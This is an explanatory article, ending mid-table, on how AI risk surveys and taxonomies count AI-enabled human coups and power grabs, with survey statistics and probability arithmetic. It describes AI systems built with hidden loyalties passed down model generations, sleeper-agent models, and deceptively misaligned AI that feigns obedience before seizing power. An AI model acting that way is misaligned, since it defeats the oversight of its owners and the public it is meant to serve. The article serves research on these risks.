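# How AI risk estimates and surveys count human takeovers carried out with AI

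## What is a human takeover carried out with AI, and which risk category does it belong to?

An AI-enabled human takeover is an event in which a person or small group uses AI systems that act for them to gain lasting, unaccountable control of a state or the whole world. If it happens in one country through an illegitimate seizure of power, it is an AI-enabled coup. The event is hypothetical, but it belongs to a group of possible AI disasters whose probability people now estimate. Researchers answer surveys about the chance that AI ends badly, forecasters compete in tournaments on similar questions, and some individuals have published their own probabilities. Many of them first sort the disasters into categories, and an AI-enabled human takeover doesn't fit neatly into most of the usual ones.

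*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, for instance by using it to design a pathogen. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its designers or users did not intend. *Power concentration* means that control over people and resources passes to a few people or organisations, lawfully or not.

Writers on misalignment worry most about an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control against the wishes of all the humans their makers meant them to serve. A system that seizes power on behalf of one person has not taken over in this sense, even if nobody else wanted it to happen. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines a takeover more briefly as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. *Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of control over the future, and sources differ on whether it includes cases where most humans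 lose that control to a few others.

An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A dictatorship can qualify if it never ends, but one that falls after thirty years probably would not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an example of existential catastrophe.

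### How a coup with AI would work

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, describe in detail how such a seizure of power might happen. They argue that coups are hard because even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

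The Forethought paper considers AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. This AI surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing control, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and it can operate robots that fully replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of it by 2030, if the AI is as efficient as the human brain. They take an estimate that the company will have about 10²³ computer operations a second at its disposal and divide it by the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second that other researchers attribute to the brain.

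The rest of their argument depends on three risk factors. One is *singular loyalty*, which means that AI systems openly answer to one person and not to the law or an institution. Because a head of state is often also the formal head of the military, asking autonomous weapons to obey the head of state can seem legitimate. A war could also push an army to deploy these weapons before anyone has settled how they should treat an unlawful order. This is hard to settle even in peacetime, because someone has to decide how much legal risk a system may run and whose reading of the law it should follow in a constitutional crisis.

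An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution that bought it but actually advances the interests of somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Secret loyalties are dangerous because AI systems can pass them on to the systems they design. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, and some of them would eventually design weapons for the army. By the time the army's inspectors test the weapons, the loyalty may be several generations old. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. However, Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that planting it unnoticed in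 a prominent model would be very difficult.

*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities. The number of leading developers could shrink because training costs keep rising, because the first company to automate AI research pulls ahead of its rivals, or because a government merges the existing projects into one. Inside each company, automation would reduce the number of staff who see what the newest models can do. A group with exclusive access could hack an army's autonomous weapons. Even if the army had deployed no AI, the group could secretly design and manufacture its own weapons, without human workers who might alert the authorities.

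The factors strengthen one another. Openly obedient systems can plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. Davidson and colleagues argue that if a coup happens in the country that leads in AI, the coup's leaders could come to dominate every other power and could leave AI systems to pursue their goals indefinitely. A coup in one country can therefore matter to estimates of existential risk.

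The paper reasons about mechanisms and illustrates them with invented scenarios. It explicitly makes no claim about how many people in high office would try to seize power, and its case depends on capabilities that nobody had built when it was written. It does establish that a human takeover carried out with AI is a coherent possibility, and that this possibility does not depend on how the technical problem of alignment turns out. If humans learn to align AI, someone can align it to himself, and if they fail without noticing, someone may attempt a coup with AI that only seems to obey.

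### Four test cases

The event comes in several forms, and a definition that handles one of them may fail on another.

In an *ordered coup*, a leader openly commands obedient AI systems to seize power. Davidson and colleagues trace this case to a flawed command structure, in which the army has deployed autonomous weapons that give too much weight to one person's orders and follow them even when told to overthrow the government.

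In a *secret-loyalty coup*, an insider seizes power with AI systems he has built to serve him while appearing to serve their users. In Forethought's scenario, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and orders his AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

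In a *figurehead takeover*, a human seems to rule after a coup, but the AI systems that carried it out hold the real control. Davidson and colleagues consider a similar possibility involving deceptively misaligned AI, which pretends to obey while pursuing other aims. They write that a coup with such systems might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seize power themselves.

In *gradual concentration*, a firm or a government uses AI to gather overwhelming power by mostly lawful steps, without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with such a scenario. An invented company, Apex AI, obtains three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development. By 2035, executives of Apex AI and one other firm control most of the information that the remaining members see, and they could take over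 the council outright but have no need to.

### Three ways to file the same event

A coup that someone orders AI to carry out counts as misuse if it is classified by the intent behind it. Classifying risks by cause is common in this literature. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), for example, divides them into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs", and the plotter's intent would put the coup under malicious use.

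*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) bases its argument on the distinction between a takeover by AI and a takeover by people using AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, and it calls an AI system aligned if the system tries to do what its designers or users want. If AGI is misaligned, it may disempower humanity, which the paper calls an "AGI takeover catastrophe". If AGI is aligned, the people who control it may subjugate everyone else, which the paper calls an "AGI misuse catastrophe". A misuse catastrophe seems to require that alignment has worked at least reasonably well, because people cannot carry out a plan with an AI that does not do what they want.

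On this view, a human takeover and an AI takeover are nearly opposites, because reducing the risk of one may increase the risk of the other. The contrast is weaker for a figurehead takeover, since a coup can go ahead with misaligned AI as long as the misalignment stays hidden until afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also describe human control of AGI as an unparalleled form of power concentration, so the event has two labels in the same paper.

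If risks are classified by outcome, power concentration is the natural category for a human takeover carried out with AI. 80,000 Hours treats a power grab as one of three routes to power concentration. The second is economic, where an actor grows so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. In the third, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, most people lose the ability to see what is happening and to coordinate against it. But her definition of power concentration is stricter than the everyday one, because it requires that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No institution does that today, not even the most powerful government, so a power grab over one institution does not automatically qualify. If someone used AI to carry out a coup in a medium-sized country, that would concentrate power in the everyday sense but could still fall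 short of her definition.

Grey and Segerie put power concentration in yet another category. Their three main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and they list power concentration under systemic risk, which they define as emergent threats that no single actor intended. But a coup is intended, so it fits their definition of misuse, which covers harm that nation states, corporations or individuals deliberately cause with AI. Because the coup is misuse and its outcome is listed as a systemic risk, a reader who assigned a probability to each of their headings could easily count the same coup twice. Grey and Segerie write that the categories overlap and that most real risks will combine several of them.

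In a human takeover carried out with AI, robots might surround the seat of government while communications fail and military leaders find they cannot override the automated systems. A bystander could not tell whether a person or an AI system had given the order, and might reasonably call it an AI takeover.

In a secret-loyalty coup, the AI system has a hidden objective but still passes its safety tests, which is also what people fear from a misaligned system. Davidson and colleagues recommend "alignment audits", investigations into whether a model has hidden objectives. 80,000 Hours counts these audits as protection against both human and AI takeovers, although it treats the two as separate problems. Under the definition that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use, it is unclear whether a secretly loyal system is misaligned, because it does what one of its designers wants but betrays its users.

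### A coup that fits no category

Some sets of categories can leave the event out altogether. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where they work, means to prevent severe harm. They name four areas of risk:

- misuse, where a user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer;
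- misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer;
- mistakes, where the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and which a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented.

Suppose the head of the company that developed an AI uses it to carry out a coup. If his intent counts as the developer's intent, the coup is neither misuse nor misalignment, because both require harm that goes against the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, because the AI knew what it was doing. It is hardly structural either, since one man could have prevented it by changing his mind.

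The scheme can count the coup as misuse if "the developer" is read as the company, with its board and declared policies. A chief executive who turns the AI against his country is then a user acting against the developer. Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and drew them up to group risks that call for similar remedies. But the remedies for misuse rely on the developer to vet users, monitor their requests and restrict access to dangerous capabilities, and a chief executive may be able to exempt himself from all of these. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders.

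No authority decides which of these schemes is right. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many published groupings and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and the entity from which the risk comes, which can be humans, AI, or a combination of the two. A coup with AI is easy to describe this way, as an intentional risk that comes from a combination of humans and AI. This may well be the better approach for choosing safeguards, but anyone who wants to add up probabilities still has to put each event in one category.

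### When category figures can be added

The sum of several category figures is a correct total if no event falls into two of the categories and every relevant event falls into at least one. For two categories A and B, the general rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Here P stands for probability. If A and B cannot both apply to the same future, the last term is zero and the two probabilities can simply be added. Otherwise, adding them counts the overlap twice. Gaps are harder to correct, because there is no estimate to add for an event that fits no category. A survey designer can guard against gaps by including an "other" option for whatever the named categories leave out, but this helps only if respondents think of the missing event when they answer.

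Many published figures also depend on a condition. A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another thing happens:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B).

Suppose a researcher expects advanced AI to arrive in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, and expects a coup with AI in 5 of those 50. Her probability of such a coup is 5% overall and 10% given that advanced AI arrives. Both figures describe the same belief, but a reader who overlooks the condition may think she has doubled her estimate. Estimates for different risk categories should therefore be added only if they share the same condition and the categories don't overlap.

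### One hundred futures

This example uses invented numbers to show what goes wrong when the boundaries between risk categories are unclear. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. An AI takeover happens in ten of them, an AI-enabled human takeover in five, and a mass killing by misuse, such as a man-made epidemic, in three. No future includes more than one of these, so 18 futures are bad.

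The AI takeovers count as misalignment and the mass killings as misuse. The sum depends on which category the five human takeovers are counted in.

| Where the five human takeovers go | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Power concentration only | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Misuse and power concentration | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 |
| Nowhere | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
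| Misalignment | 15 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

An event is *double-counted* when it counts toward two categories and someone then adds or ranks their figures as if they didn't overlap. Counting the five futures under both misuse and power concentration gives a sum of 23, five more than the number of bad futures. The error is easy to miss because each figure is defensible on its own. Eight futures do contain misuse, and five do contain a concentration of power.

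An event is *dropped* when it fits no category's definition, so no figure includes it. The sum is then 13. A questionnaire that asked only about AI systems escaping human control and terrorists killing large numbers of people would drop human takeovers carried out with AI, and nobody could tell from the answers that anything was missing.

An event is *absorbed* when it is counted in a figure that readers take to be about something else. If the five are counted under misalignment, the total stays correct at 18, but misalignment rises from 10 to 15, and its share of the bad futures rises from 56% to 83%. A funder who divided a budget by those shares would spend too much on making AI do what its operators want, which is also what the leader of an ordered coup needs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.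 If they are right, the funder's extra spending would go to work that makes the human takeovers hidden in the misalignment figure more likely.

Rankings depend more than totals on how experts read the headings. The table's first two rows each count every future once and give the right total, but misuse leads power concentration by 8 to 0 in one row and trails it by 3 to 5 in the other. Two experts with identical beliefs about the future could therefore rank the dangers differently.

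The figurehead takeover puts two of the listed events into one future. Suppose that in two of the five human takeovers, the AI systems later push the human aside. Sorting futures by who holds power in the end gives 12 AI takeovers, 3 human takeovers and 3 mass killings, for a total of 18. Counting every takeover along the way gives 12, 5 and 3, for a total of 20. The difference is the number of futures that contain both kinds of takeover, which depends on how the two are related, including whether they are statistically independent. If a forecaster publishes only the 12 and the 5, without that overlap, readers can't work out the total.

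## Do surveys that ask for one overall risk figure count human power grabs?

When a survey asks for a single overall probability of disaster, a coup carried out with AI can't be counted twice, because there are no category figures to add up. But each respondent still has to decide whether such a coup belongs in the answer. If some include it and others don't, the published average mixes two different quantities. If most include it, the average covers human coups as well, and readers who take it for a forecast of extinction or AI takeover are misreading it.

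Some widely quoted overall risk figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people took part. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

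### Does rule by a few people disempower the species?

Suppose an AI-assisted coup leaves a dictator in control of the whole world, and his AI systems keep his regime in place forever. Whether this counts depends on what "the human species" means, and the wording allows two readings. On a *collective reading*, the species keeps its power as long as any human holds it, just as humanity has walked on the moon because twelve men have. The dictatorship then doesn't count, because the dictator is human. On a *majority reading*, the species loses its power when almost all of its members do, so the dictatorship counts.

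The words "similarly permanent and severe" set a high bar on either reading, because the comparison is with extinction. An ordered coup or a secret-loyalty coup could therefore count only on the majority reading, and only if its leader went on to rule the whole world permanently. The wording does not distinguish between AI systems that obeyed the leader openly and those that obeyed in secret.

A figurehead takeover counts on both readings if the AI systems extend their control to the whole world, because then no human holds power. Gradual concentration is harder to classify, because AI advances have to *cause* the disempowerment. A fictional firm like Apex AI owes its position to council seats and lawful appointments as well as to its technology, so a respondent who blames the politics more than the AI might leave this scenario out, even on the majority reading.

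AI Impacts seems to have intended the collective reading. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains that her team went beyond literal extinction to include scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity". Humanity under a permanent dictator would not have ended in that sense, although some people would call the outcome equally bad. However, respondents saw only the question, and few of them had a worked-out theory of disempowerment. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans.

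Grace lists as a limitation that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes the respondents had in mind, and notes that some of them mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. Her team tested its questions on people who thought aloud while answering. The same method could show whether people more naturally read the question as including or excluding human power grabs.

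Two respondents with the same beliefs about the future can give considerably different answers if they read the question differently. In the invented example of 100 futures, ten contained an AI takeover, five a human takeover and three a mass killing. Suppose that all the takeovers are worldwide and permanent, and that humanity recovers from the mass killings. A respondent with these beliefs would answer 10% on the collective reading and 15% on the majority reading.

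Readers of the published figure see little of this ambiguity. Grace and colleagues present the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes how the team framed its question, puts disempowerment in brackets after extinction. Grace herself warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading, particularly if extinction and disempowerment bring different causes to mind. If respondents counted human takeovers in the 5%, those takeovers are therefore part of a figure that many people associate with extinction.

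### A narrower question with a higher answer

The 2023 survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. About half, 1,321 people, received the version about "future AI advances". Another 661 received a version in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining 655 received the general version with a limit of 100 years. The three groups make up 95% of everyone who took part.

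The version about control fits human takeovers much less well. In an ordered coup, humans have not lost control of AI, because one of them is using it as he wishes. A secret-loyalty coup is harder to classify, because the insider controls the systems but everyone else, including their official owners, does not. The table assumes that the outcome of each test case is permanent and worldwide, and that respondents accept AI as its cause.

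| Test case | "Future AI advances", collective reading | "Future AI advances", majority reading | "Human inability to control" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coup | No | Yes | No |
| Secret-loyalty coup | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Figurehead takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual concentration | No | Yes | No |

However a respondent reads the question, the version about control covers fewer futures. Any catastrophe caused by humans losing control of advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, but AI could cause a catastrophe while doing what somebody wants. A catastrophe from loss of control therefore cannot be more probable than a catastrophe from AI advances in general.

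Respondents nevertheless gave the version about control a higher probability than the general one. Grace and colleagues report medians of 10% and 5%, and means of 19.4% and 16.2%. The medians were the same in 2022, when the groups were much smaller. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 2023 result, because the two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, calculated from the published standard deviations. Nobody answered both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but as a group the respondents rated one way the outcome could happen as more likely than the outcome itself.

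Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. A description brings evidence to mind, and the strength of this evidence is its *support*, written s. When people judge whether A or its alternative B will happen, the probability they give to A is

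P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, without naming either. Support theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the possibilities tends to raise the total, because people don't think of everything that a general description includes. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

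The AI survey shows a more extreme version of this effect, in which a single named part exceeds the whole. The inequality permits this because s(A) can be smaller than s(A₁). Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found an example in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the following year, and asked others about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an earthquake in California is only one way such a flood could happen.

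The phrase "future AI advances" is like the flood with no stated cause, because respondents have to think of a route to catastrophe themselves. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives them one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general description has a support of 1 and its alternative has a support of 19. The judged probability is then 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If mentioning lost control raises the support to 2 and leaves 18 for the alternative, the judged probability becomes 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

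The results fit support theory but don't rule out other explanations. Some respondents may have misread the narrower question as asking how likely a catastrophe would be if humans could not control AI, and that estimate could reasonably be higher. The gap between the medians is also exaggerated, because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a modest shift in opinion can move a median from one to the other. The means are only 3.2 points apart.

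These answers can't show how much of the risk comes from people who use AI successfully. The general question covers catastrophes from AI in or out of human control, while the narrower one covers only those in which humans have lost control. Subtracting the second answer from the first should give an upper limit on the human takeovers in the general figure, because the difference would also include other disasters with AI under human control. But the narrower question got higher answers, so the difference is minus 5 percentage points for the medians (5% and 10%) and minus 3.2 points for the means.

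Support theory also suggests that answers to the general question could leave out human takeovers that fit its definition. A respondent might agree, if asked, that a permanent world dictatorship disempowers the species. But if she doesn't think of that possibility while answering, it adds little or nothing to her estimate. A question that named it would probably get a higher estimate, and part of the increase would come from naming it.

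Everyone who completed Grace and colleagues' survey also divided 100% among outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The example for "extremely bad" was human extinction. A lasting dictatorship fits this category more easily than it fits "extinction or disempowerment", because respondents only had to judge how bad the outcome was, not who had lost power to whom. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment.

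Grace and colleagues suggest that the similar medians might mean that most of the "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or severe disempowerment. The medians would also be similar if respondents had included dictatorships in both answers or in neither. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed that some respondents may think severe disempowerment is good, but then admitted comparing the wrong questions. The proposal would still help explain why the two means differ, since people who welcome disempowerment would count it in one answer and not the other. The format may matter too, because the number of options offered can change how people distribute probability.

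### The most recent AI Impacts figures

AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered. Their mean answer was 18.2%; 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less.

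Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests, since the mean rose by only about two points. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, had already given a probability of at least 10%. Only a small additional share had to answer 10% or more for the median to move from one round number to the next.

The wording stayed the same, so it is still unclear whether human takeovers count. Combining the versions adds to the uncertainty, because the 18.2% pools answers to a question that excludes coups people order AI to carry out with answers to two questions that may include them. The figure is useful as a rough measure of how worried researchers are, but it doesn't correspond to any single definition of the catastrophe.

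Journalists have translated "disempowerment" differently. Portfolio, writing in Hungarian, describes a lasting and severe human *hatalomvesztés*, or loss of power, which could easily make readers think of a dictatorship. It also stresses that the figures are not probabilities of certain extinction. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same mean and median but uses *oslabení*, a weakening of humanity, which is more likely to make readers picture a species in decline.

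The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, and it excluded people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts drew its list from. These researchers may well have thought more than most about who would control a very powerful AI. The answers were also almost two years old when they were published.

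Other researchers still use the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, made by 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Models that gave similar figures may have been estimating the risk of different events. They may also have repeated estimates from their training data, so the similarity of their answers is weak evidence about the risk itself.

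*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used an adapted version of the question, which added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. The paper attributes the large difference from the AI researchers' answers mainly to who chose to attend and to other differences between the surveys, including the added word.

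### Concern about authoritarian rulers

AI Impacts did ask about human rulers, but in a part of the survey that doesn't produce probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations", 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was also 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and it was highest for false information, at 86%.

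The 2024 answers were similar. Portfolio reports that 69% to 72% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about each of dangerous groups, authoritarian control and growing inequality. Only 46% felt this way about a powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario that most writing on AI takeover focuses on.

These ratings don't show that respondents think human takeover is more likely. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may rate a scenario as concerning because it is probable, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the ratings can't separate these reasons. One respondent may be extremely concerned about a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, while another may choose the same answer because she is almost certain that existing dictatorships will improve their surveillance. The 73% can't be converted into a probability, and the survey's totals for extinction or disempowerment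 don't include it.

The scenario is also only loosely related to an AI-enabled coup. It concerns rulers who already have power and use AI to control their populations. That could contribute to a gradual concentration of power, especially if their control became permanent. But it doesn't describe an ordered coup or a secret-loyalty coup, so people worried about those had no obvious reason to express that worry here.

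The ratings could still help answer the earlier question of what respondents had in mind. According to AI Impacts, about half of the 2023 respondents rated these scenarios, and the question on extinction or disempowerment came at the end of the survey. Researchers could compare the answers to that question from people who had just considered authoritarian rulers with those from people who had not. If the first group gave higher numbers, that would suggest some people include human rule once they think of it. The test would be rough, because the first group had also just considered ten other dangers.

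### The survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security

People who work on existential risk might read "disempowerment" more consistently than AI researchers in general. A survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading people in that field, provides some evidence. The organisers ran it in February 2026, before the event, and 59 attendees agreed to let their answers be published. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

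The question resembles the one AI Impacts used, but it omits "severe" and "of the human species", sets a deadline of 2100, and does not specify AI as the cause. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore this group's estimate of total existential risk, or something close to it, rather than of the risk from AI alone.

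The comments that the organisers published with the answers show that respondents used several definitions of disempowerment. One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences" still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A dictator's preferences are human, so his rule might not count as disempowerment under this definition. But "reflected" suggests preferences that people would hold after careful thought, and the wishes of one person who seized power may not qualify.

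Another respondent counted humanity as disempowered only if it has lost control and few or none of its values survive. A human takeover might meet the first condition, but it would not meet the second if the dictator shared many ordinary values. A different respondent wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. This respondent was thinking about individuals rather than the species as a whole, which is close to the majority reading and makes it easier to count a dictatorship as disempowerment.

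Respondents also disagreed about whether disempowerment is a catastrophe. One person put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of permanent disempowerment at a significant level, but added that such a future might not be bad. If others thought the same, part of the 25% is for futures that they would not call existential catastrophes. The shorter wording makes this more likely than in the AI Impacts survey, which counted disempowerment only if it was as severe as extinction.

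The organisers did treat human takeover as a separate category elsewhere in the same survey. They asked whether people who work on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, with a permanent authoritarian state as the example, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected highly capable AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

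But the organisers didn't ask how likely a human takeover was, or for a separate probability of AI takeover, although the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris volunteered 35% for the latter over the next ten years in the online discussion of the results. The preference for more resources can't replace these probabilities. A respondent could believe AI takeover is four times as likely as human takeover and still want to move money to preventing human takeover because few people work on it. One person said their ratings mainly reflected which problems were most neglected. Another thought human takeover was important and might be easier for politicians and the public to understand.

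A reader also objected to the result, arguing that the organisers had selected attendees partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas. The attendees had then received reading material in which prominent members of that cluster recommended more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The reader thought that polling such a group mostly amplifies opinions already influential in it, and that presenting the result as agreement among leaders in the field is misleading. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

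An organiser accepted that the event drew on a particular group and that some of the talks and the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, but thought the critic had overstated their influence. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers began to rank them by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks from aligned AI did well. Many attendees had probably considered these questions long before, and many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, although the organiser did not have the full data.

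The votes are reasonable evidence against the suggestion that the organisers pushed the topic on unwilling readers. They don't resolve the complaint about selection, because the voters were the same selected people. Without a record of who read what before answering, it is unclear how the reading material affected the answers. The memos could have affected the 25% figure too, by prompting some attendees to count permanent dictatorship as disempowerment.

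The critic also argued that some attendees may have read the resource question as asking how to divide a fixed budget, while others may have wanted the whole field to grow and voted for more of almost everything. The average of −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover could therefore reflect a belief that the work already has enough funding, rather than a belief that the danger is small.

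## What did researchers say when asked to divide AI catastrophe among scenarios?

An overall risk figure would be easier to interpret if respondents also divided it among particular disasters. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a rare attempt to get researchers to do this. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, mostly at research organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and 75 of them answered. The results are now dated, since the survey predates ChatGPT by more than two years and Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups by almost five.

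Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered anything else. The answers are conditional on that catastrophe, so 15% for misuse means 1.5% overall if the respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions:

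- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
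- War: a war between humans, made worse by AI, causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.
- Misuse: one or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI.

The survey defined catastrophe broadly, counting any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included futures where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A permanent world dictatorship would easily qualify, and even a fairly comfortable oligarchy might, if it closed off much better futures. Respondents didn't have to decide whether such a regime disempowers "the human species", the phrase that made the AI Impacts question ambiguous.

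One reader noticed that the definition also covers a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if it had been built in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so. Some respondents may therefore have assigned part of their 100% to disasters that aligned AGI could have prevented, while others may not have considered them.

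### Which option covers a human takeover?

The definition of misuse, "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors", does not specify a kind of harm. Read literally, it covers using AI to seize the world as well as using it to design a plague. The one exception is "misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI", which belongs under war.

Which option covers a human takeover therefore depends on whether there was a war and what started it. The takeover counts as misuse if a general's robots occupy the capital overnight and his regime comes to rule the world without a war, but as war if he conquers the world in a war that would not have happened without AI. The war figure can thus include human takeovers, which few readers would expect.

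The exception also leaves an overlap between the war and misuse scenarios. It excludes misuse only in wars that AI brought about, but the war scenario also includes wars that would have started anyway and that AI made catastrophic. Suppose two countries go to war over a border dispute unrelated to AI, and one of them uses autonomous weapons to conquer the world and rule it forever. This fits the war scenario because there would have been no catastrophe without AI. It also fits the misuse scenario because the war would have happened without AI, so the exception doesn't apply.

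The table assumes that the outcome of each test case is permanent and bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

| Test case | Best-fitting option | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered coup | Misuse | Counts as war if the leader goes on to conquer the world in a war that AI brought about |
| Secret-loyalty coup | Misuse | Same as for the ordered coup |
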